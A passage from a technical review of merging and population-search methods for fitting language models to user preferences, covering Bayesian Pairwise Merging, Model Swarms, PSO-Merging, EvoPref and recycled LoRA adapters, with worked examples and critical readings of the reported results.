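The method clearly beats the equal merge, and even ten comparisons gave some improvement in all three tasks. It also beats coefficients that a language model guessed from the user's description, which suggests that users' choices are a better basis for setting coefficients than their descriptions.

The reported win rates somewhat overstate the advantage, though. If each undecided judgement counts as half a win, the win rates against the equal merge at 100 comparisons fall from 91.7%, 77.1% and 64.3% to 76.5%, 71.9% and 58.6%. The equal merge also seems to be a weak baseline in radiology, since the base model was harder to beat.

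Maximum-likelihood coefficients won all six comparisons in the table. They use the same choice model without the prior, so the loss comes from the Bayesian part of the method. A likely reason is that averaging over uncertain weights pulls the coefficients towards equality, and the equal merge is not a good model. In a further test that fits this explanation, Shen and colleagues mixed the maximum-likelihood coefficients with equal ones. At 100 comparisons, the mixtures did worse against their method than the unmixed coefficients did in every task.

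The posterior mean gives steadier coefficients than maximum likelihood. At 100 comparisons in radiology, the total difference between coefficients fitted to separate samples of a user's choices averaged 0.47 with the posterior mean and 0.81 with maximum likelihood. But users see only the answers, so steadier coefficients matter little if the answers are worse.

Training a separate policy for each user with DPO also beat merging in five of the six comparisons, though merging's 49.0% win rate for stories is too close to call. Merging's one win, 57.6% in radiology, shrinks to 51.0% when undecided judgements count as half. Merging takes less compute per user, but training the radiology library of experts took 2,900 steps of reinforcement learning, while DPO took 40 steps per user. The library would have to serve more than 70 users before it saved any training steps, and each reinforcement learning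 step takes more compute because the model has to generate answers.

The posterior can also indicate how uncertain the weights are, but with few comparisons it mostly reflects the prior. In simulations that followed the method's own assumptions, its 90% intervals contained the true values 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. Intervals from the prior alone did equally well and were slightly narrower. When Shen and colleagues doubled the parameter of the Dirichlet prior, coverage of the weights fell to between 71% and 77%.

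The only human evaluation involved one of the authors, who chose between captions while playing the role of a children's picture-book editor and then a magazine editor. Without knowing which model had written which caption, the author preferred the picture-book model to the equal merge by 44 to 8, with 48 ties, and the magazine model to the equal merge by 84 to 7. In each role, the author also preferred the matching model to the one for the other role by a wide margin. This shows that the method can follow human choices, but the author was playing a role and knew the hypothesis.

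The simulated users were also sensitive to wording. The ward clinician and the emergency doctor each initially preferred the model fitted to their own choices. After the researchers paraphrased the clinician's description, the simulated clinician preferred the clinician's model in only 34.5% of decided judgements. The other five pairs of users kept their preferences after paraphrasing.

### Merged policies against directly trained ones

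The method requires accurate estimates of a user's preference weights, and those weights must also be good mixing coefficients. Shen and colleagues state the second requirement as an assumption and test it in captioning. They used the inferred weights to score each of the 21 experts, the equal merge and 20 random merges, and chose the candidate with the highest total. This was always a single expert, and it outscored the user's own merge in 125 of 126 cases. The user's merge therefore almost never maximised the inferred utility, which is what would happen if rewards changed linearly with the mixing coefficients.

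In radiology, however, choosing the candidate with the highest inferred utility worked much worse than Bayesian Pairwise Merging, which uses the inferred weights to merge the models. The chosen candidate's win rate against the equal merge was 53.5 points lower at 100 comparisons and 21.8 points lower at 500. The inferred utility is evidently a poor guide to which whole model the simulated users like, at least when the candidates include experts that are each optimised for a single metric.

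The weights can also be used to train a new policy directly. Shen and colleagues did this for two of the radiology users, training on the 29 rewards weighted by the inferred preferences. Against the merge, the ward clinician's new policy won 59% of decided judgements (confidence interval 36% to 77%) and the emergency doctor's won 49% (42% to 56%). The results show no clear benefit from direct training, but the test was too small to rule one out.

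Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) made a more systematic comparison in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, also from September. They used a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained with a version of DPO in which a weight sets the balance between the two objectives. They trained models with helpfulness weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, merged each neighbouring pair in equal parts, and compared each merge with a model trained directly at the weight in between.

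| Target weight on helpfulness | Helpfulness, direct | Helpfulness, merged | Harm, direct | Harm, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 2.53 | −0.29 |
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 5.54 | 4.37 |
| 0.5 | 3.46 | 3.51 | 7.94 | 8.09 |
| 0.7 | 3.54 | 5.09 | 10.58 | 10.86 |
| 0.9 | 4.75 | 6.81 | 11.97 | 12.42 |

(Two reward models supplied the scores. Higher helpfulness and lower harm are better.)

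Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that merging doesn't reliably match direct training, since five of the ten differences were statistically significant. But at 0.3 the merged model was better on both scores, and at 0.7 and 0.9 it was much more helpful and only slightly more harmful.

The directly trained models are also an unreliable baseline. At weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, a neighbouring model from the original set beat the direct model on both scores. For example, the model trained at 0.6 scored 4.47 for helpfulness and 9.86 for harm, both better than the direct model at 0.7. This shouldn't happen if each run finds the best policy for its weight. Each weight had only one training run, so part of the gap is probably noise between runs.

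The experiment is also an easier test of merging than the one in Rewarded Soups, because models trained at reward weights of 0.2 and 0.4 have similar objectives, while the objectives of two single-reward experts may have little in common. The result supports training a few policies at intermediate reward weights and merging neighbours to cover the weights between them, but it doesn't show that merging two single-reward experts would be enough.

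Some pairs of objectives do not need a carefully chosen coefficient. In separate experiments on HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, Tsoi and Dönmez found that helpfulness and correctness favoured different answers in under 3% of comparisons, and training improved both at every weight they tried. Helpfulness and concision favoured different answers in 77% of comparisons, and the choice of weight mattered. Counting these disagreements before training is an easy way to decide whether to let users choose the weight. This method failed on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings, though long and repetitive outputs had distorted the scores there.

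### Changing the coefficients or the experts

Several methods try to make merged models better reflect the preferences they are meant to fit. *LiNeS* (2024) takes the already trained experts and scales their updates by layer depth, with the smallest factor for the earliest layers. These layers hold the most general features, which a merge should change least.

Spectral Souping, which Chow and colleagues introduced in May 2026, allows negative coefficients, so a merge can move away from an expert. Shen and colleagues adapted its method for estimating coefficients to their own data. The simulated users preferred the resulting models to those from Bayesian Pairwise Merging in 14 of 15 comparisons, and the other was a tie. The advantage remained when both methods combined the adapters in the same way.

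Negative coefficients may help most in captioning, where Bayesian Pairwise Merging won only 14% to 19% of decided judgements. One of the captioning rewards gives higher scores to captions with a higher reading grade, but one of the simulated users wants captions that a six-year-old can read. Non-negative coefficients can leave the reading-grade expert out of a merge but can't reverse what that expert learned. The adapted version of Spectral Souping is not a full test of the method, which collects feedback as it goes and uses features derived from the policies instead of reward scores.

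*Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that merging single-reward experts with the user's preference weights is suboptimal, and instead trains each model for merging on a combination of rewards. This could help in the example with two steep directions, because a model trained on the equal-weight sum would already be at 0.1 and 0.9, the point that no merge of the original experts can reach.

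Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to training data in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, published in October. They merged a maths expert with a code expert, both based on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. As the share of the code expert rose, accuracy on a maths benchmark fell from about 85% to below 50%, and no intermediate merge matched both experts. The merges performed much better when each expert's training data contained 70% of its own subject and 30% of the other. When they merged an expert in short answers with one in long reasoning, the resulting model wrote at much the same length whichever mode the prompt requested. Mixed training data largely restored the difference.

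These experts learned from worked examples, not preference rewards, so the results may not carry over to experts rewarded for brevity and accuracy. The full method trains the experts for a while, tests many merges on every objective, and continues from the merge with the best average score. An optimiser uses the results so far to propose which coefficients to try next, so the coefficients don't come from anyone's stated or inferred preference weights.

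## Running a particle swarm search over model weights

Ten experts can be merged in far too many ways to try them all, so a developer looking for the merge with the highest utility needs a rule for what to try next. One such rule is particle swarm optimisation, which James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart published in 1995. A group of candidate solutions, called particles, moves through the space of possible solutions. Each particle moves partly towards the best point it has visited and partly towards the best point any particle has visited.

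In *Model Swarms*, Feng and colleagues treat each language model as a particle and its weights as the particle's position. Their ten starting experts were LoRA adapters for Gemma-7B, each fine-tuned on a different set of instruction data, such as code, scientific literature or step-by-step reasoning.

### The procedure

The search first expands the ten experts to 20 particles. For each new particle, it picks two experts at random, draws a number $t$ between 0 and 1, and interpolates to get $t\,x_a + (1-t)\,x_b$. Each particle starts with a velocity equal to the difference between a randomly chosen particle and itself. The random choice keeps the particles from all moving towards the best one at the start.

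The search then scores every particle with the utility function $f$. It records the best position that each particle $i$ has visited as its personal best $p_i$, and the best and worst positions that any particle has visited as the global best $g$ and global worst $g_w$.

In each iteration, every particle gets a new velocity:

$$v_i \leftarrow \frac{1}{C}\Big[r_v\phi_v v_i + r_p\phi_p(p_i - x_i) + r_g\phi_g(g - x_i) - r_w\phi_w(g_w - x_i)\Big]$$

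The $v_i$ term is inertia, which keeps some of the old velocity. The next two terms pull the particle towards its personal best and the global best, and the last pushes it away from the global worst. The developer sets the coefficients $\phi$. The factors $r$ are random numbers between 0 and 1, drawn again for each particle in each iteration. $C$ is the sum of the four coefficients, each multiplied by its random factor. Dividing by $C$ makes the new velocity a weighted average of the four vectors, so only the relative sizes of the random factors matter.

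The particle then takes a step of length $\lambda$ along its new velocity:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \lambda v_i$$

The search scores the new position and updates the records. It multiplies $\lambda$ by 0.95 each iteration, so after 50 iterations the step is about 8% of its original size.

If a particle goes five iterations without improving on its personal best, the search puts it back at that position with zero velocity. From there, it moves towards the global best and away from the global worst. If the particle holds the global best, only the push away from the global worst can move it. The search stops when the global best hasn't changed for ten iterations, or after 50 iterations, and returns the global best.

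| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Particles | 20 |
| Inertia $\phi_v$ | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Pull towards personal best $\phi_p$ | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Pull towards global best $\phi_g$ | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Push from global worst $\phi_w$ | 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 |
| Initial step length $\lambda$ | 0.5 to 1.0 |

(Ranges are in steps of 0.1.)

### One update by hand

Suppose a model has only two weights. A particle is at $x = (1,1)$ with velocity $(1,0)$. Its personal best is $(1,2)$, the global best is $(3,2)$ and the global worst is $(0,0)$. If all the random factors are 1 and the coefficients sum to 1, then $C = 1$.

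| Term | Arrow | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | (1, 0) | 0.2 | (0.2, 0) |
| Towards personal best | (0, 1) | 0.4 | (0, 0.4) |
| Towards global best | (2, 1) | 0.3 | (0.6, 0.3) |
| Away from global worst | (1, 1) | 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1) |
| New velocity | | | (0.9, 0.8) |

With a step length of 0.5, the particle moves to $(1 + 0.45,\; 1 + 0.40) = (1.45, 1.4)$. If this position scores higher than $(1,2)$, it becomes the new personal best, and if it also beats $(3,2)$, it becomes the global best. The next step length is 0.475.

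The random factors change the direction of travel. If the factor on the personal-best term had been 0 and the others 1, the velocity would have been $(0.9, 0.4)/0.6 = (1.5, 0.67)$, and the particle would have moved to about $(1.75, 1.33)$. A real search applies the same arithmetic to every number in the adapter, using the same four random factors for all of them.

### What the search can reach

An adapter typically has millions of weights, but this search can vary only a few quantities. Each interpolated particle is a weighted sum of two experts, with weights that add up to one. Each starting velocity is a difference between two particles. The velocity formula adds multiples of the old velocity and of differences between positions that the search has already visited. A step adds a multiple of that velocity to a visited position, and a restart returns to one. By induction, every candidate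 therefore has the form

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{10} a_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{10} a_i = 1$$

where $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_{10}$ are the starting experts. The set of all such points is the experts' affine span. Two different experts span a line and three usually span a plane. Ten span at most nine dimensions, because nine of the coefficients determine the tenth. The ten interpolated particles don't add any dimensions, since they already lie in the span.

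*Model Swarms* is another way of choosing mixing coefficients. Unlike Bayesian Pairwise Merging, it allows negative coefficients, because inertia and the push away from the global worst can carry a particle beyond the region between the experts.

The argument depends on using the same random factors for every weight. Standard particle swarms draw separate factors for each dimension, and Oldewage, Engelbrecht and Cleghorn describe sharing them as a common mistake in *The Importance of Component-Wise Stochasticity in Particle Swarm Optimization*. They prove that a swarm with shared factors stays in the span of its starting positions, velocities and personal bests. They also tested a ten-particle swarm of this kind on standard mathematical functions, shifted so that the best point lay either inside or outside that span. In 25 dimensions, the swarm did significantly better with the best point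 inside the span in 120 of 165 comparisons and significantly worse in 23.

For language models, though, the restriction to shared factors may be useful. Weighted averages of models fine-tuned from one base often work. With a separate factor for each weight, the search would take one weight mostly from one expert and its neighbour mostly from another, and that mixture might not work as well. Oldewage and colleagues mention an earlier swarm that deliberately used shared factors to keep its particles within a problem's constraints.

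The geometry is slightly different if the search moves each adapter's $B$ and $A$ matrices separately. The candidate's update to the model is then

$$\Big(\sum_i a_i B_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j a_j A_j\Big)$$

which includes the cross terms described earlier. The updates lie on a curved surface instead of a flat one, but nine numbers still determine each of them.

Nine dimensions of weights can still produce a wide range of behaviour, because a network's answers don't change linearly with its weights. A model between two experts can therefore give different answers from both. Feng and colleagues tested the search on questions from four datasets that every starting expert had got wrong. For 36.0% to 53.5% of these questions, depending on the dataset, at least one particle gave the correct answer after the search. This is a lenient test, since one of the particles may have guessed correctly.

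### Choosing the experts

The choice of experts determines which models the search can find. To test whether diversity helps, Feng and colleagues ran the search with one expert copied ten times, two copied five times each, five copied twice each, and ten different experts. Results generally improved with the number of distinct experts, and ten different experts beat ten copies of one by 35.3% on average.

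But ten copies of one expert are a single point in weight space. Interpolating between them gives the same point, and the differences between them are all zero, so no particle moves. The 35.3% therefore measures the benefit of searching at all. The runs with two experts, which span one dimension, and five experts, which span up to four, are better evidence that diversity helps.

Feng and colleagues tested whether the search could add new information to the models by using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, as the utility function. They found that the search couldn't reliably improve perplexity. They note that changing the weights could in theory add information, but the search can only change them in directions that the experts supply, which may explain the failure.

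The search is better suited to rebalancing what the experts learned than to teaching them something new. If a developer wants to search for a warmer writing style, at least some of the experts should differ in warmth. Suppose that memorising a document required a change in a random direction among 10 million adapter weights. The part of this change within a nine-dimensional span would be about $\sqrt{9/10{,}000{,}000}$, or 0.1%, of the whole change's length. The changes that real documents require aren't random, and perplexity might well improve on text similar to an expert's training data.

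A low starting score is a poor reason to leave an expert out of the search. In 56.9% of the searches on four datasets, the particle that finished best had started in the bottom half. That is close to the 50% we would expect if starting rank made no difference.

A deliberately harmful expert is more of a concern, because it can influence the result even though it is unlikely to win the search. Feng and colleagues argue that the search is robust to such an expert because an expert affects the others only when it becomes the global best. But in their algorithm, the search can also interpolate with it or point a starting velocity at it, and if it becomes the global worst, every other particle moves away from it.

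**Number of experts.** Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, ran *Model Swarms* with two to ten LoRA experts for Gemma-2-2B. Accuracy on a maths benchmark rose from 10.1% with two experts to 16.2% with four, and was 15.0% with ten. The corresponding figures on a commonsense benchmark were 64.9%, 70.4% and 69.6%. Beyond four experts, most differences were no larger than the variation between runs, though scores for recognising emotions in dialogue kept rising slightly.

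The researchers attribute this levelling off to redundancy among the experts, and say that performance must fall once redundancy passes a threshold. But if the larger set of experts includes the smaller one, its span includes the smaller span, so the best achievable validation score can't fall. A worse result must mean that the search failed to find the best point in the larger space, or that a higher validation score didn't carry over to the test questions.

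Wang, Xu and colleagues also recommend merging experts from different fields, but their evidence is weak. They used another search method, GENOME, to merge a physics expert with a chemistry expert, and the merged model scored 56.2 on writing titles for physics texts, compared with 56.1 for a merger of two physics experts.

**Adding directions without training.** *PSO-Merging* (Zhang, Zhang and Feng, 2025) adds the base model and a sparsified copy of each expert to the starting swarm. Each copy randomly drops about 80% of the changes that fine-tuning made to the base and multiplies the rest by five. Three experts then give seven particles, which can span six dimensions instead of two. Including the base lets the search weaken all the experts' changes at once, which usually isn't possible with only the experts because the coefficients must sum to one. The sparsified copies add random directions,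 which may be less useful than those from a new expert.

*PSO-Merging* doesn't push particles away from the global worst, and it runs for only five steps on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. On three base models, merging an instruction-following, a maths and a code expert gave average scores 0.8 to 4.6 points above the best competing method. It also beat an evolutionary search over mixing coefficients by 3.9 to 9.2 points. Zhang and colleagues say they gave both searches the same number of evaluations, but they allowed about 15 for the evolutionary search, while seven particles over five steps need 35. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a swarm finds better coefficients than other methods given the same number of evaluations.

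### Settings and ablations

Feng and colleagues measured the contribution of each part of the algorithm by removing it. The table shows test scores on general knowledge (MMLU), commonsense sentence completion (HellaSwag), graph problems (NLGraph), and declining to answer when appropriate (AbstainQA).

| Version | MMLU | HellaSwag | NLGraph | AbstainQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full algorithm | 0.583 | 0.652 | 0.672 | 0.175 |
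| No interpolated particles | 0.504 | 0.587 | 0.530 | 0.099 |
| Starting velocities of zero | 0.516 | 0.615 | 0.523 | 0.049 |
| No random factors in the velocity | 0.544 | 0.611 | 0.547 | 0.147 |
| None of the three sources of randomness | 0.528 | 0.611 | 0.541 | 0.072 |
| No push from the global worst | 0.534 | 0.631 | 0.534 | 0.025 |
| Constant step length | 0.517 | 0.611 | 0.536 | 0.095 |
| No restarts | 0.532 | 0.628 | 0.532 | 0.131 |

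Removing all the randomness lowered scores by 23.5% on average. Much of this comes from AbstainQA, where a small absolute loss amounted to a 59% drop. On the other three datasets, the average drop was 11.7%. The effects are also not additive, since removing only the interpolated particles lowered scores more on the first three datasets than removing all the randomness did.

Tuning may account for part of the gap. The full algorithm's scores come from the best of many runs with different settings, chosen by validation score. Its average over all settings was 0.557 on MMLU and 0.585 on NLGraph. The version without randomness was 5% and 8% worse than these averages, compared with 9% and 19% worse than the best runs. If the reduced versions had fewer runs, the table overstates how much each part matters.

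The exact coefficients seem less important. Average MMLU scores stayed between 0.553 and 0.559 whatever the value of any one setting. The largest effect was on NLGraph, where the average was 0.565 with a push of 0.01 away from the global worst and 0.606 with a push of 0.1. Since 0.1 was the highest value tested, a stronger push may be worth trying.

Researchers disagree somewhat about inertia. Feng and colleagues say low inertia encourages exploration because the other models then have more influence, while Zhang and colleagues say momentum helps a particle escape a local optimum. On NLGraph, inertia values from 0.1 to 0.3 gave averages between 0.582 and 0.590, so the choice made little difference within that range.

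To reduce the risk of getting stuck, Feng and colleagues suggest drawing the random factors from between −0.2 and 1, so that a particle occasionally moves in the opposite direction. This could help it explore the span but wouldn't let it move outside the span. Developers would also have to avoid values of $C$ close to zero, which would make the velocity extremely large.

### Time and storage

Computation grows linearly with the number of particles and iterations, and most of it goes to generating answers to score. With 20 particles, 50 iterations and 200 validation prompts, a run generates up to 20 × 51 × 200 = 204,000 answers, counting the initial scoring as an extra round, though many runs would stop earlier.

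Tuning multiplies this computation. The settings in the table of ranges allow 1,350 combinations, and Feng and colleagues sampled from them with a limit of 200 to 1,000 runs. At full length, 200 runs would generate about 41 million answers. A single run with arbitrary settings takes much less computation but is less reliable. In their tests, 73% of runs beat the best competing method.

They also tried skipping evaluations, either in some iterations or for some particles. Skipping up to 80% of evaluations made the search up to 80% faster and lowered performance by 6.0% on average. Evaluating particles in parallel also speeds up the search, but coordinating more GPUs adds overhead, and on their machine the search ran fastest with five.

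A search with $n$ particles stores $3n + 1$ adapters: a position, a velocity and a personal best for each particle, plus the global worst. The global best is always some particle's personal best, so it needs no separate copy. Twenty particles require 61 adapters, which is manageable because adapters are small. Storing 61 full 7-billion-parameter models at 16-bit precision would take about 850 gigabytes.

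Using the affine span, a developer could store even less by keeping the ten experts and recording each position, velocity and personal best as a list of ten coefficients. The developer would then rebuild an adapter only to score it. These lists would also show how much each expert contributed to the final model.

### Combining models with different architectures

Weight arithmetic requires all the experts to share an architecture. Feng and colleagues propose a variant, token swarms, that combines the models' next-token probabilities instead. Particle $i$ is a list of coefficients $l_{i,1}, \dots, l_{i,n}$, and it chooses each token from the distribution

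$$t_i' = \sum_{j=1}^{n} l_{i,j}\,t_j$$

where $t_j$ is expert $j$'s distribution. At the start, each particle gives its own expert a coefficient of 1 and the others 0. The swarm then moves these coefficients with the same velocity formula. If one expert gives a token a probability of 0.6, another gives it 0.2, and the coefficients are 0.7 and 0.3, the combined probability is 0.48.

In a prototype with four Gemma-7B experts and four Mistral-7B experts, all eight particles improved, and the best score rose by 5.7% on one dataset and 11.9% on the other. But a token swarm may have to run all eight experts for every token it generates, whereas weight merging produces one model. Gemma and Mistral divide text into different tokens, so the developer has to match their vocabularies before adding the probabilities. Negative coefficients can also make a combined probability negative.

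A later algorithm, *Heterogeneous Swarms*, uses particle swarms to optimize how several models work together. It represents the system as a directed graph whose edges show where each model's output goes. The search alternates between improving this graph and adjusting the models' weights, using one utility function to score the whole system.

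## Judging the evidence for population search

A swarm can find merges that score higher than any of its starting experts, but a higher score doesn't guarantee that people will prefer the answers. Feng and colleagues tested *Model Swarms* on two preference targets, which were scores from reward models and the quality of answers on topics their annotators had chosen.

### Scores from reward models

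The table gives average scores on 550 test instructions. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Greedy soup starts with the best expert, tries adding the others to the average one at a time, and keeps each addition only if the validation score rises.

| Method | General | Verbose | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 0.562 | 0.642 | 0.490 |
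| Plain average of ten experts | 0.612 | 0.572 | 0.540 |
| Greedy soup | 0.609 | 0.649 | 0.553 |
| PPO | 0.574 | 0.641 | 0.527 |
| DPO | 0.617 | 0.682 | 0.599 |
| *Model Swarms* | 0.621 | 0.770 | 0.639 |

On the general reward, the search beat DPO by 0.019 on the 200 validation instructions but by a negligible 0.004 on new instructions. A plain average of the experts scored 0.612 and the best single expert scored 0.562, so averaging alone gives about 85% of the search's improvement over that expert.

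The gains on the other two rewards are much larger. The search beat DPO by 0.088 on the verbose reward and by 0.040 on the concise one. Length makes up half of each score, so if general quality were equal, these leads would mean that the search's answers were 18 percentile points longer than DPO's under the verbose reward and 8 points shorter under the concise one. The headline gain of 14.6% seems to come from the validation instructions, because the largest gain over the best competitor on the test instructions is 12.9%.

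The search therefore seems to be good at controlling length, but the baselines don't include a model prompted to give longer or shorter answers, which is the simplest way to get them. Feng and colleagues discuss two other simple controls. They warn that limiting output length can cut answers off and that penalizing the token that ends an answer can lower quality, but they give no scores for either. All these results come from Gemma-7B, an open model from 2024. Newer models probably follow requests about length more reliably, so a prompted baseline would be even harder to beat today.

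DPO and PPO could probably have done better too. Both had only the same 200 instructions as the search. A reward model scores answers automatically, so a developer could easily train on thousands of instructions, though the limit would be fair if people had to label every answer. The search can score up to 1,020 answers to each instruction in one full-length run, and the reported model is the best of 200 to 1,000 runs. Feng and colleagues list settings for the merging baselines but not for DPO or PPO. PPO probably overfitted, because its score fell from 0.628 on the validation instructions to 0.574 on the test instructions, while the plain average lost only 0.013.

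Overfitting also affects a comparison on ordinary tasks, where Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the 200 validation examples. The search scored higher than fine-tuning on all six datasets, including 0.459 to 0.279 on the maths problems in GSM8K. But on three of the six, fine-tuning scored below the best starting expert. A developer could avoid at least part of that loss by holding back some examples and stopping training early.

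### Topics chosen by the annotators

For the 16 topics, a Gemini model's average rating of the answers rose 17.6%, from 6.33 to 7.44 out of 10. Scores from an automated factuality checker rose 17.0%, from about 0.47 to 0.54. Human annotators preferred the new answers in 70.8% of comparisons on average.

The Gemini ratings are the weakest of these measures. Gemini 1.5 Flash both guided the search and rated the test answers, so part of the gain may reflect biases in its ratings. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model in the same family, wrote the validation and test prompts, so a search that exploits a quirk of this family could look successful even on new prompts. The factuality scores and human judgements are better evidence because the search didn't optimise for them.

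The human results vary a lot by topic. With 25 test prompts per topic, the new answers won 24 comparisons each on legal AI and aircraft AI. On electric vehicles, they won 11, tied 7 and lost 7. On social networks, they won 14 and lost 11, which could easily happen by chance.

The 13 annotators were internal researchers interested in the topics, which helped them judge the content, but they were also colleagues of the people who built the system. Three of them judged the answers about PhD applications and agreed reasonably well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.62 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Feng and colleagues report no agreement figure for the other 15 topics.

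Annotators were told to pick the better answer "in the broadest sense possible" and to leave factual accuracy to the separate check. The results therefore show that the answers improved in general, but not that the search learned what each annotator liked.

The annotators also compared the new answers only with answers from before the search, not with answers from DPO or the plain average. Since averaging alone gave most of the improvement on the general reward, it might also explain much of the annotators' preference. Testing this would have taken another 400 judgements, as many as the original evaluation used.

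### Other ways of moving through weight space

LoraHub, a method for combining LoRA adapters, gives each adapter one coefficient. These start at zero, and a black-box optimiser adjusts them to improve results on a few examples of a new task. The coefficients don't have to sum to one, so ten adapters give ten dimensions to search, compared with nine for *Model Swarms*. The two methods can reach almost the same merges and differ mainly in how they search.

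In the tests by Feng and colleagues, LoraHub scored 0.603 on the general reward, 0.619 on the verbose one and 0.561 on the concise one. Unless their version restricted the coefficients, LoraHub could have reached a merge much like the one that scored 0.770 on the verbose reward, but failed to find it. It also had less chance to find it, because they gave it 200 runs of up to 500 candidates each, while a single swarm run can test 1,020.

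Evolutionary merging treats each way of combining models as a member of a population. The algorithm keeps the best members and combines or alters them to produce the next generation. Akiba and colleagues used it to combine a Japanese language model with a maths model. Their search covered both the mixture of weights and the route data takes through the models' layers. A new route can produce a network that no weighted average could match.

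Feng and colleagues tested a much narrower version, which interpolated the layers of the two best experts for at most five rounds. It scored 0.607, 0.570 and 0.536 on the three rewards, almost the same as the plain average, so the comparison is weak evidence of what the original method could do.

Other methods don't need existing experts because they change all the weights at random and keep what helps. One of these, MeZO, picks a random direction $z$, measures the loss a small distance $\epsilon$ either side of the current model, and moves towards the lower side:

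$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta+\epsilon z)-\mathcal{L}(\theta-\epsilon z)}{2\epsilon}\,z$$

Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and the two losses are 2.004 and 2.000. The fraction is then 2, so the model moves $2\eta$ in the direction opposite to $z$. An evolution strategy works similarly but tries many random directions at once and averages them, giving more weight to those that score well. Neither method is limited to the span of a set of experts. However, a single random direction among billions gives little information about where the best model lies, so these methods usually need many more steps than gradient training. *EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites MeZO as evidence that methods without gradients can match ordinary fine-tuning.

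**EvoPref.** Their own method evolves a population of 32 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B. Each generation goes through these steps:

1. Every adapter answers the same 256 prompts. A reward model scores the answers for helpfulness and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, scores them for harmlessness. A fixed set of 100 questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark supplies the honesty score.
2. An archive divides the possible combinations of the three scores into 1,000 cells and keeps at most one adapter in each.
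3. Selection favours adapters that no other adapter beats on all three objectives, and among those it favours the ones with the most unusual combinations of scores.
4. Mutation adds random noise to every adapter weight. In 30% of cases, the algorithm also mixes the adapter with one from the archive.

Mutation lets the search leave the span of the starting adapters, whereas *Model Swarms* can't leave it. The mixing step averages the $A$ and $B$ matrices separately, so it introduces the cross terms described earlier. After 50 generations, the archive holds about 187 adapters with different balances of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. A developer can choose among them without further training.

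The main measure of success is preference coverage, the share of 50 prompt groups on which accuracy exceeds 60%. The table gives medians, mostly over 30 runs.

| Method | Preference coverage | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 67.1% | 74.9% |
| ORPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| Random search | 68.8% | 71.3% |
| CMA-ES, an evolution strategy with one combined objective | 72.5% | 74.0% |
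| SMS-EMOA, another multi-objective method | 78.2% | 74.8% |
| EvoPref | 82.5% | 75.5% |

EvoPref improves coverage considerably but RewardBench accuracy very little. Removing the preference for unusual combinations lowered coverage to 70.0%, and removing the archive lowered it to 71.2%, so both help keep the population diverse.

But the coverage figures may not be comparable. Guo and colleagues define coverage for a whole set of models in their theoretical argument. If they also count a group of prompts as covered in the experiments whenever any adapter in the archive handles it, an archive of 187 adapters has a large advantage over a single ORPO model. Random search also beat DPO on coverage, and the table omits the original Mistral model, so it is unclear how much any of these methods improved on it.

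The theoretical argument contains a mistake as well. Guo and colleagues predict that the fraction of preferences covered will be at least

$$1-e^{-\mu T/(g^3c)}$$

where $\mu$ is the population size, $T$ the number of generations, $g^3$ the number of cells and $c$ the average number of cells per preference. With their values of 32, 50, 1,000 and 4, the result is 0.33. They report a prediction of about 0.80, close to the observed coverage, but that is the result only if $c$ is left out.

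Guo and colleagues used Llama Guard both to help select the adapters and to rate their safety on the test prompts. *Model Swarms* also reuses a judge for its safety evaluation. The full TruthfulQA test in Guo and colleagues' study includes the 100 questions used in the search, and they acknowledge that they ran no human evaluation. Their three objectives describe general qualities, so the diversity in the archive doesn't show that the adapters suit different people.

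### Recycled adapters and a simple baseline

Population searches often assume that useful experts are already available. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, tested this assumption with 958 Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct adapters that users had uploaded to Hugging Face. They tried to improve the model on 62 tasks, including maths, science questions and text classification, using 100 labelled examples per task.

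Adaptive merging uses such examples to set the mixing coefficients, but a developer could use the same examples to train a new adapter. Liu and colleagues therefore compared each merging method with both the unmodified model and an adapter trained on the 100 examples. They also tried adding that adapter to the pool before merging.

| Method | Public adapters only | With the new adapter in the pool |
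|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 30 adapters | 49.6% | 53.6% |
| LoraHub | 56.3% | 66.3% |
| AdaMerging | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| π-Tuning | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 65.2% | 67.5% |

(The unmodified model scored 46.7% and the new adapter alone scored 65.7%.)

Merging public adapters clearly improved on the unmodified model. But only π-Tuning beat the new adapter without including it in the pool, and π-Tuning trains the adapters themselves as well as their coefficients. LoraHub, the gradient-free method in the table, scored more than nine points below the new adapter. Liu and colleagues' method picks the 30 adapters that score highest on the examples and learns a separate coefficient for each weight matrix. It beat the new adapter by 1.8 points, but only when that adapter was in the pool.

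A control experiment suggests that little of this gain came from knowledge in the public adapters. When Liu and colleagues kept the new adapter but replaced the public ones with random numbers of similar size, accuracy was 67.2%, almost the same as with real adapters. They suggest that merging acts mainly as regularisation, reducing overfitting to the 100 examples. However, standard ways of reducing overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, raised the new adapter's accuracy to at most 65.9%, so ordinary regularisation doesn't fully explain the effect.

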